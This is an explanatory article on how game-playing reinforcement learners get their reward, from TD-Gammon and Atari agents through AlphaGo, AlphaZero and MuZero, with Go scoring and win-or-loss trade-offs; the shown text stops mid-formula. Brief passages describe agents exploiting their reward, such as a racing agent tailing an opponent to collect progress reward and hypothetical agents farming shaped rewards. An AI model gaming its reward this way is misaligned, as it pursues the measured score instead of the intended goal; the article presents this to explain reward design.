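# How Go and StarCraft II Supply the Reward for Reinforcement Learning, and Why Most Tasks Do Not

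## Reinforcement learning, and how games first supplied its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, without being shown the right action. It tries something, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards in later attempts. Programs that learned this way reached professional strength in the board game Go and the computer game StarCraft II between 2015 and 2019. In both games, the reward that mattered most was whether the program had won, which a computer can determine without help once the game is finished. Few other tasks have such a clear result. There are no fixed rules for judging whether an essay is good or a diagnosis is wise, and a good deal of research since then has gone into finding a reward to use in place of winning.

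### Reward, return and value

The learner is called the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is always a single number and often zero. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. In the game programs of the last decade, the policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called *weights*. The network takes the state as input and assigns a probability to each possible action. Training changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

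An agent that always took the nearest reward would play badly, since a sacrifice now may pay off later. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the total of the rewards from the present step to the end. Many methods also shrink rewards that lie further off, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the discounted return at step t as

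$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

where r with a subscript is the reward at that step and T is the step at which the game ends. Take a game of 200 moves in which every reward is zero except for a +1 at the last move, for winning. With γ at 0.99, the return at the first move is 0.99 to the power 199, or about 0.14. With γ at 1 there is no discount, and the return at every move of the game equals the final result.

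A *value function* estimates the return to expect from a given state. Value is a prediction of reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing the two first among practical pitfalls. A chess position may have a high value even when the first reward is thirty moves away. If the game gives a reward only at the end, any value assigned to an earlier position is the program's own estimate.

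Rewards that arrive at most steps are *dense*, and rewards that arrive rarely, perhaps only at the end, are *sparse*. Sparse rewards make it hard to work out which earlier actions caused a later reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. A player who loses after 200 moves receives a single −1, which doesn't show whether move 63 was a mistake. Designers often respond with *reward shaping*, which means adding intermediate rewards. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes how OpenAI tried both shaped and sparse rewards with a program for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The shaped reward was a weighted sum of many signals from the game. A version rewarded only for winning and losing trained about ten times more slowly and partly levelled off midway. But a chess program whose shaped reward includes capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

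### Who writes the reward

In reinforcement learning, a person has usually written the program that computes the reward, called the *reward function*, even though diagrams show the reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrates this with one of the field's oldest exercises, in which an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. Someone decided that keeping the pole upright was good and wrote code in the simulator that gives more reward the longer it stays up.

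In harder tasks, developers revise the reward many times. Sony AI's program for the racing game Gran Turismo earned reward for progress along the track. With only that reward, it learned to follow a fast enough opponent rather than try to pass, because following earned plenty of reward without the risk of a collision. After seeing this, the developers added a reward for overtaking.

The reward in Go is usually zero at every step until the game ends, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Someone still has to write the program that determines who won, and that program depends on the rules of the game.

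### How the two games end

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who fills every empty crossing next to an enemy group removes that group from the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, each side then counts its stones on the board plus the empty crossings they enclose, White adds a fixed compensation for moving second (normally 7.5 points), and the higher total wins. Human players first remove the stones that both accept as doomed, so the count depends partly on agreement. A program needs a more mechanical method, so computer Go uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board. Mathewson notes that these rules give every game a computable score and differ from other rule sets only in rare cases. They also forbid any move that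 recreates an earlier position, so a game cannot repeat endlessly.

StarCraft II, which Blizzard Entertainment published in 2010, is a real-time war game, so players don't take turns. In the usual one-on-one match, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers minerals and gas, spends them on buildings and soldiers, and tries to destroy the other side. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they can lose to an army they never saw. The match ends when one player has no buildings left or, far more often among good players, when one concedes. Draws are possible but rare. The software records the result without any counting.

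People use the word "score" for three different quantities in games like these. The *in-game score* is the points counted during play, as in Pong, an electronic table tennis game played to 21 points. *Faster Deep Q-learning using Neural Episodic Control*, a 2018 paper, uses those points directly as reward: +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent does, and 0 otherwise. The *margin* is the size of the final difference. In Go, for example, Black may win by half a point or by forty and a half. The *outcome* is only win, loss or draw. StarCraft II is a nearly pure example, because a player who barely survives has won just as fully as one who lost nothing. The game does keep a running score, but that score does not decide the match. A reward of +1 or −1 for the outcome is meant to leave out the margin, so a half-point win gets the same reward as a crushing one.

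### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed in the early 1990s, was the first to show how far a learner could get from the results of games alone. Backgammon players roll dice and race their checkers along a track, sending the opponent's exposed checkers back to the start when they land on them. The first player to take all their own checkers off the board wins, and the win counts double, as a "gammon", if the opponent has not yet taken any off.

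Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, estimated that backgammon has more than 10²⁰ possible states. Because of the dice, each turn can also continue in several hundred ways, too many for the deep look-ahead that worked in chess. Programmers had therefore relied on an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is and which they built over long periods with human experts. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned its evaluation function from a database of expert games.

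TD-Gammon had no such teacher. Its network took in a board position and gave out four numbers, one for each result that it distinguished: a plain win or a gammon, for White or for Black. The same network chose the moves for both sides, by evaluating every legal move and playing the one with the best expected result for the side to move. After each move the program changed its weights w by the rule

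$$w_{t+1}-w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here Y is the network's estimate at a given move, and α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. The gradient ∇ measures how strongly each weight affects an estimate. The bracket is the central term of the method, which is called temporal-difference learning. If the position looks better after the next move than it did before, the earlier estimate was too low, and the weights shift to raise it. The parameter λ sets how much the correction applies to earlier estimates. When λ is 0, only the latest estimate is corrected, and when λ is 1, all earlier ones are corrected equally.

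Until the game ends, the network only compares its estimates with each other. At the end, the actual result z replaces the next estimate, and the bracket becomes z minus the last estimate. Over thousands of games, estimates for positions near the end become accurate, and these then correct the estimates for earlier positions. This is how TD-Gammon dealt with credit assignment. Its reward included slightly more than who won, since a gammon counted double, but that rule is part of backgammon and Tesauro did not have to invent it.

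At first, with random weights on both sides, games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit the opponent and to play safe. A version that received only the raw position of the checkers reached Neurogammon's level after 200,000 games. In the abstract of an earlier paper, *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro reports that the program played at a strong intermediate level without built-in knowledge. It came close to the world's best only after he added hand-crafted features to the input, which were numbers that encoded concepts from expert play. TD-Gammon's reward therefore came entirely from the results of games, but its strongest play also depended on a description of the board that people had partly designed.

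Against leading players, TD-Gammon 1.0 lost a net 13 points over 51 games in 1991, and version 2.0 lost 7 over 38 games the next year. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, and the later change in how experts played is perhaps better evidence of the program's strength. For some thirty years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls by advancing one checker to an exposed point. TD-Gammon rated another play higher, which it could hardly have done by only imitating experts. A few top players tried that play in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 the old move had almost vanished from serious competition.

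### Why a two-player zero-sum game suits self-play

TD-Gammon trained by *self-play*, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses to mean training against copies or past versions of the agent. Most of self-play's famous successes come from *zero-sum* games, in which the players' payoffs always sum to zero. When one of two players gets +1, the other gets −1. Go and two-player StarCraft II matches are both zero-sum.

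One finished game yields a reward for both sides, and a program can play millions of games without anyone watching. More importantly, the reward is zero-sum, so one side gains only what the other loses, and two copies of the program cannot raise their rewards together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the survey's contrasting case, the players can gain or lose jointly, since two suspects who both lie to the police serve two years each and two who both confess serve seven. If a programmer rewarded both sides in Pong for every ball they returned, two copies could learn to pat the ball back and forth forever, collecting reward without ever learning to win a point.

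Self-play also always provides an opponent of the right strength. A beginner that plays only champions receives −1 every time, and a reward that never varies gives no information about which moves were better. The same beginner wins about half its games against a copy of itself. As it improves, its opponent improves too, so the task gets harder at the same pace.

Self-play doesn't guarantee progress, because a player can learn to beat its current self without becoming stronger in general. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous choice each time without improving. Zhang and colleagues call such games non-transitive. Tesauro also worried that in games without chance, two copies of a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself in those positions.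 Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

He thought the dice had helped TD-Gammon learn. They pushed the program into positions it would not have chosen, and they helped even randomly played games end, so there was always a reward. They also made the chance of winning change gradually from one position to the next, whereas the value of a chess position under perfect play jumps between win, draw and loss. Later experience seemed to support his view. Early attempts to apply the method to chess, Go and checkers did less well, and Mnih and colleagues report a widespread belief that it worked only in backgammon.

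IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took an older approach. It searched through possible continuations and used an evaluation function to score each position it reached. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue's evaluation weighed some 8,000 features of a position, most of which its engineers created and tuned by hand with help from grandmasters. The results of games had shaped TD-Gammon's evaluation, but Deep Blue's engineers used results mainly to check how well they had built theirs.

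### Atari, and a game where points are rare

The next widely noticed learner took its reward from points counted during play. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind, a London company, trained a neural network on games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. Mnih and colleagues gave it the pixels of the last four frames that it processed, the list of legal actions and the change in the game's score, which served as the reward. The network estimated the return for each action. During training it moved each estimate towards a target, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state:

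$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated return for taking action a′ in the next state s′. To find out what paid, the agent at first chose its actions entirely at random and then did so less and less often. One design, with the same settings throughout, played seven games. It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three.

The programmers of Breakout and Space Invaders wrote scoring rules to keep people playing, and decades later those rules happened to give DeepMind a dense, usable reward function. The researchers did not have to define good play themselves. Because scores run on very different scales from game to game, they changed every positive reward to +1 and every negative one to −1 during training, and left zeros alone. This "clipping" let them use the same learning rate for all the games. It changes nothing in Pong, where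 each point is already worth one, but in Space Invaders the agent gets the same reward for hitting a flying saucer worth 200 points as for hitting an invader worth 5. Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt the agent's performance. The agent was therefore trained to maximise a simplified version of the score, which was itself only the game makers' stand-in for playing well.

DeepMind published a larger study in 2015, covering 49 games. The agent did well on many of them but averaged zero points on Montezuma's Revenge, where a professional human tester averaged more than 4,000. The player in that game starts in an underground room and scores the first points by reaching a key on the far side, but loses a life by falling or touching a rolling skull. Pressing buttons at random wins or loses a point every few seconds in Pong, but almost never reaches the key in Montezuma's Revenge.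 As long as every reward is zero, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. DeepMind did not pass the human benchmark on this game and all the others in a standard set of 57 until 2020, when it used a program that also received a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

In Go, a program receives a single reward per game, after about 200 moves. But the rules force every game to end, and when a program plays itself, one side wins. Even a very weak program therefore receives a reward of +1 in every game it plays against itself.

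## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn from wins and losses, 2015 to 2020

For a long time, that guaranteed reward did not produce a strong Go program. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are about 10³⁶⁰ possible games, compared with about 10¹²³ in chess. No program can search them all to the end. A chess program can stop after some moves and count pieces to estimate who is ahead, but a stone in Go has no fixed value, and Plaat notes that no scientist had found hand-written rules that worked for Go. In 2015 the best programs played like strong amateurs. That October, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, became the first to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap.

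### The reward, and what it did to the policy

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, define a reward function r(s) that is zero at every step before the last step T. The outcome for the player to move at step t is

$$z_t = \pm r(s_T)$$

which is +1 if that player goes on to win and −1 if that player goes on to lose. There is no discount, so if Black wins a game of 201 moves, the 101 positions in which Black was to move get the label +1, and the 100 in which White was to move get −1.

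The first stage of training did not use this number. DeepMind took about 30 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, an internet Go server, and trained a 13-layer policy network to predict the human's move. On positions held back for testing, the network's first choice matched the human's 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups. This kind of training is called *supervised learning*. It gives the network an answer to match for every position, so it avoids the long, random start that TD-Gammon went through. But it rewards the network for matching human moves even when those moves are mistakes.

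In the second stage, DeepMind copied the network and had the copy play against random picks from a growing pool of its own earlier versions, so that it would not learn only to beat its latest self. After each game, the researchers changed the weights ρ by the rule

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to move a in position s. The fraction is the direction in which to shift the weights to make the chosen move more likely. Multiplying by z keeps that direction if the player won and reverses it if the player lost. This method is called *policy gradient* learning.

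The method assigns credit crudely, making every move by the winner more likely, including blunders, and every move by the loser less likely. It works because bad moves turn up more often in lost games, so over many games they become less likely. AlphaGo's policy trained on 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, in a day on 50 graphics processors. In a second pass, DeepMind replaced the multiplier z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with z minus the estimated value of the position, which makes the updates less noisy. If a player wins from a position with an estimated value of 0.9, the multiplier is only 0.1, because the win was expected. If the same player loses, it is −1.9.

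The resulting policy won more than 80% of its games against the supervised policy. Both had the same structure, and the new policy had started from the supervised policy's weights, so this gain came from the outcomes of self-play. Without looking ahead, the new policy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest freely available Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations for each move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

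### Learning to predict the winner

DeepMind then trained a *value network*, which takes a position and estimates z as a number v between −1 and +1. Because z is always either −1 or +1, its average from a position is 2P − 1, where P is the chance of winning. A v of 0.2 therefore means a 60% chance of winning, and a v of −0.8 means a 10% chance.

Training moved the network's prediction v towards the actual result of the game from which each position came. DeepMind first used the human games, in which successive positions differ by a single stone but all share one result. The network memorised who had won each game instead of learning to recognise a winning position, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games in its training data but 0.37 on others. DeepMind then generated more than 30 million new games with the self-play policy and kept only one position from each, so each game supplied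 only one training example. The errors were then 0.226 and 0.234, close enough to show that the network had stopped memorising.

To get varied positions, the researchers let the supervised policy play each game up to a random point, inserted one random legal move, and let the self-play policy finish the game. They kept the position just after the random move and the final result.

### Monte Carlo tree search

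In a match, AlphaGo used both kinds of network inside a *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that researchers had introduced for computer Go in 2006. The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the present position by running a large number of simulations. Each simulation starts from the present position and moves down the tree, always taking the move with the largest sum Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, and u is a bonus,

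$$u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and N is the number of simulations that have already tried it. At first the search mostly follows moves that look natural to the policy network. Each visit lowers the bonus, so later simulations go mainly to the moves with the best results.

When a simulation arrives at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network estimates v. A small, fast policy also plays the game out to the end, which is called a *rollout*, and the program works out who won. The fast policy matched expert moves only 24.2% of the time, but it needed 2 microseconds to choose a move, while the large network needed 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo then mixes the estimate with the result of the rollout:

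$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

With λ at 0.5, as it was in the matches, a position with v = 0.4 and a lost rollout gets a value of −0.3. The program includes this value in the average Q of every move on the path to that position, then starts the next simulation. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits. The program therefore applies the rule for deciding the winner thousands of times during a real game, as well as during training.

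The supervised policy network supplied P, although it was a weaker player than the self-play policy. AlphaGo did better with the supervised network, and Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play policy concentrates on a single best one. The self-play policy contributed to the matches through the value network, which had learned from that policy's games.

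Silver and colleagues measured how much AlphaGo's parts contributed to its playing strength by removing some of them and comparing Elo ratings. On the Elo scale, a player with a 230-point lead wins about 79% of games. The complete program, running on one machine, was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without rollouts. The policy network alone, with no search, was rated 1,517, and the best commercial program was rated 1,929.

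### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. From 5 to 9 October 2015 it played Fan Hui, the European champion from 2013 to 2015, under an impartial referee. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which had shorter time limits and, by prior agreement, did not count.

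A stronger version of AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo won four games to one, losing only the fourth. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), this version had larger networks than the one that played Fan Hui, and its value network had learned from quick games that the full program, including its search, played against itself. DeepMind repeated this process several times, so that better play produced better training games.

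The most famous move of the match was the 37th of the second game. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a common technique in which a player places a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. But AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, where players had long believed it gives the opponent too much territory along the side. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game. David Silver, who led the project, told reporters that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000.

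AlphaGo's search could choose such a move even though the program began by copying people. If P is tiny, the bonus u is tiny too, so the search would have rarely visited the move unless its results were very good. Those results came from the value network and the rollouts, which estimated who would win rather than what a human would play. A single game can't prove that the move was right, since AlphaGo might have won without it.

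### How a program decides who has won

Learning from wins and losses depends on a program that takes a finished board and returns the winner. To train AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games, DeepMind used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in ten short statements in *The game of Go*. Under their main definition, a point *reaches* a colour if a path of adjacent points, all in the same state (empty, black or white) as the first, leads from it to a point of that colour. A player's score is the number of points that player's stones occupy plus the number of empty points that reach only that player's colour.

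To score a board under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a program checks the stones around each connected region of empty points. If the stones are all one colour, the region belongs to that player, and if they are of both colours, it counts for neither. A player who wants to remove a dead stone, one the opponent cannot save, must capture it before the game ends. This is tedious for people, and Tromp and Taylor let them agree on which stones are dead after two passes in a row. A program in self-play can keep playing until it has captured the dead stones.

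White's compensation, called *komi*, was 7.5 points in DeepMind's games, and the half point makes a tie impossible. Suppose Black finishes with 184 of the board's 361 points and White with the other 177. Komi raises White's total to 184.5, so White wins by half a point. Every position with Black to move gets the label −1, and every position with White to move gets +1. If Black had finished with 144 points and White with 217, White would have won by 80.5, and the labels would have been the same. But if Black had taken one more point from White in the first game, Black would have won 185 to 183.5, and every label would have changed sign. Because a larger win earned no extra reward, later versions of AlphaGo often gave up points when they were ahead.

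Even with the ban on repeated positions, an untrained program that plays at random can go on for a very long time, especially since AlphaGo Zero, unlike earlier programs, had no rule against filling in its own territory. DeepMind therefore stopped any game that reached 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and scored it as it stood.

The other rule is resignation. The version that played Fan Hui resigned when its best move had a value below −0.8, or about a 10% chance of winning. Resigning in self-play saves computing time, but the −1 then comes from the program's own estimate instead of a count of the board. If that estimate were wrong, the program would train on false results that agreed with its mistake. To guard against this, DeepMind played 10% of the self-play games to the end without resignation. It then set the threshold so that the program could have won fewer than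 5% of the games it resigned.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and never used human games. Its input was the current board position, the seven before it, and whose turn it was. A single network replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks, and it output a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points and a pass) and a value v. The search used no rollouts, so it evaluated positions by v alone, except finished games, where it used the actual result.

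Training repeated a cycle of playing and learning. The program played both sides of a game and ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The share of visits that each move received formed a list of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a game the program picked moves at random in proportion to π, to keep the games varied, and after that it took the most visited one. At the end, the scoring program determined z. The network then trained on positions from the latest 500,000 games to reduce a quantity called the *loss*:

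$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the network has predicted the result well, and the second is small when its move probabilities p are close to π. The third term, in which θ stands for all the network's weights and c is 0.0001, discourages large weights, which tend to go with memorising.

In a simplified example from the game that Black lost by half a point, Black is to move and has only three legal moves. The network gives the moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gives the position a value v of 0.2. After the search, the moves' shares of the visits are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Black lost, so z is −1.

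- The first term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. If Black had won, it would have been (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64.
- The second term is −(0.7 × ln 0.5 + 0.2 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.2), or about 0.89. The lowest it could be for this π is about 0.80, when p equals π exactly.
- If the squares of all the weights add up to 1,000, the third term is 0.0001 × 1,000, or 0.1.

The loss is then about 2.43. Training lowers v from 0.2 towards −1 and raises the probability of the first move from 0.5 towards 0.7. The network also trains on many similar positions with different results, so one lost game doesn't bring v all the way to −1. If the side to move won 60% of those positions and lost 40%, the error would be smallest with v at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, its starting value.

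The outcome z appears only in the first term, so it corrects the value estimates but no longer trains the policy directly, as it did in AlphaGo's second stage. With better values, the search more often visits moves that lead to wins, and the policy then learns to choose those moves without a search. The next search starts from the improved policy and improves on it again. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because its choices are usually much stronger than those of the network that guided it.

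After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. The current best network then produced another 25,000 games.

### What it achieved without human games

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours per side, and won all 100 games.

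A second run of AlphaGo Zero used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the hand-made input features and the rollouts. The ratings below come from a separate tournament, with five seconds per move.

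| Program | Used human games | Hardware when playing | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | yes | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | yes | 48 of Google's tensor processors | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes, to begin with | 4 tensor processors | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | no | 4 tensor processors | 5,185 |

A lead of 327 points predicts about 87 wins in 100, which is close to the match result. But DeepMind ran these games itself, and the opponents were mostly its own programs. Silver and colleagues included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating the ratings because self-play bias would otherwise make AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, so even the finished program depended on looking ahead for most of its strength.

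The match with Master doesn't isolate the effect of training on human games, because the two programs also differed in their inputs and their use of rollouts. DeepMind made a closer comparison by training a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves. On professional games, this network chose the same move as the human 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the network that had taught itself for three days. Yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training, which suggests that some of what it had learned differed from human play.

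The evidence on predicting winners is less clear. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network predicted the results of professional games better, but their table shows it with the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, but in a different order. After three hours it tried to capture stones greedily, as beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. By 70 hours it was playing long, balanced games, one of which White won by half a point. It found several *joseki*, the standard sequences of moves in a corner, and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It learned surprisingly late about ladders, long zigzag chases across the board that beginners learn in their first lessons.

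The reward alone can't explain this success, because earlier programs had used it. RLGO learned by self-play to predict the winner of a game of Go, while NeuroGo learned to predict which points each side would own. Both reached only a weak amateur level. RLGO judged a position by adding up weights for three-by-three patterns of stones. AlphaGo Zero had a much larger network, used search during training and played millions of games, which together let it make better use of the same reward.

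### AlphaZero adds draws

To teach AlphaGo Zero a different game, DeepMind would have to replace the rules, the scoring, the board format and the use of symmetry. A Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or mirrored, so AlphaGo Zero could treat each position as eight equivalent ones. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move only forwards. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without using symmetry. AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights and using nearly identical settings. It updated that network continually instead of testing each new version against the best so far, as AlphaGo Zero had done.

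The reward changed only to allow draws, so z could now be −1, 0 or +1. The value v therefore estimated the average outcome instead of the chance of winning. A guaranteed draw is worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing, as in chess tournaments, where a draw earns half a point. DeepMind added a rule that a chess or shogi game counted as a draw if it exceeded a set number of moves, while an overlong game of Go still received a Tromp-Taylor score. Silver and colleagues suggest that having only two possible results may have made Go easier for a neural network to learn.

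AlphaZero trained quickly but needed a lot of hardware. It used 5,000 tensor processors to generate games, and played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 and 21 million of Go in 34. It then played 100 games of each against a leading program, with one minute per move. It lost no games to Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, but drew many. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8.

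Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero searched only 80,000. Stockfish judged positions with hand-made features, such as piece values and king safety, much as Deep Blue had done. AlphaZero started without piece values or recorded openings, yet during self-play it found and regularly used the twelve chess openings that people play most.

In Go, AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. DeepMind did not repeat the 40-day training for AlphaZero. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) described the method in *Science* a year after the preprint. DeepMind later adapted the method to mathematical proof in AlphaProof.

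### MuZero learns a model of the game

AlphaZero needed the rules throughout its search to determine which moves were legal, what the board would look like after each one and whether the game was over. That limits it to tasks with a perfect simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature* in 2020, introduced MuZero, which doesn't need the rules during its search. One part of MuZero's network turns the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each move MuZero considers, a second part computes the next hidden state and the reward for reaching it. A third part estimates the policy and the value, as in AlphaZero. Training only requires the hidden state to lead to accurate predictions of reward, policy and value, so it doesn't have to match the board in any way a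 person could read.

In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero while evaluating each position with a smaller network, and in chess and shogi it matched AlphaZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as having no knowledge of the rules. Its search did work without them, except for a list of the legal moves in the actual position on the board. But the rules still decided who won each training game, and that result, scored as −1, 0 or +1 at the last step, was the only reward. MuZero could learn how the game works from its own experience, but it could not have learned that the larger area wins without being given the results.

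The same program also learned 57 Atari games, and there its reward was the in-game score. This required a different target for the value. In the board games the target was the final result. An Atari game can run for 30 minutes, so MuZero added up the rewards of the next ten steps and used its own estimate for the rest:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}$$

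Here u is the number of points scored at a step, ν is the value that the search estimated ten steps later, and γ is 0.997. Unlike DeepMind's 2013 program, MuZero did not clip its rewards. Its network predicted large numbers in compressed form, roughly as their square roots, and MuZero reversed the compression before the search used them. A flying saucer in Space Invaders therefore again counted for far more than an invader.

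Schrittwieser and colleagues measured each result on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. MuZero's median over the 57 Atari games was 2,041%, and it beat the best earlier learning program in 42 of them. But it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, as DeepMind's 2015 agent had, and in Pitfall!, another game where points are hard to find. MuZero learns to predict rewards from the rewards it has received. If it never reaches the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, its model will probably predict zero reward for every course of action, and searching longer will not help it choose between them.

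## What the win-or-loss reward did and did not secure in Go, 2016 to 2026

AlphaGo gave up points when it was ahead because its reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Suppose that late in a game one move wins by half a point with probability 0.99, and another wins by 20 points with probability 0.95. The expected reward is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for the first move and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the second. AlphaGo would play the first, giving up 19.5 points to cut its risk of losing from 5% to 1%.

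Some moves give up points without making the win any safer. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) shows a nearly finished game of Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, where AlphaZero valued every possible move above 0.99. The search then had almost no basis for choosing the quickest win. If the best move has a value of 0.996 and a careless one 0.995, a tiny error in the network can reverse their order. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) reports that such careless moves occasionally give up a winning advantage and so can lose the game.

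### Why programs did not simply maximise the margin

A Go program could use the score margin as its reward. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) reports that since the early work on Monte Carlo Go, the strongest programs had generally used win or loss instead, because the margin was known to be less robust. When a search averages margins over its simulations, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a nearly certain narrow win.

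Suppose one move always wins by half a point, while another wins by 60 points in 30% of simulations and loses by 20 in the other 70%. The average margin is 0.5 for the safe move and 18 − 14 = 4 for the gamble. A program that maximised the margin would gamble and lose most of these games. With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the averages are 1 and −0.4, so the program chooses the safe move.

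The win-or-loss reward works less well in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones. The stronger side's chance of winning may be close to zero whatever it plays, so a program's estimates of that chance do little to help it choose a move. A program trained only with a komi of 7.5 is also unsuited to games with a komi of 6.5, which is common among professionals.

Morandin and colleagues kept the win-or-loss reward but varied the komi. Their program, SAI, estimates the chance of winning if the player to move had x extra points:

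$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+k+x)}}$$

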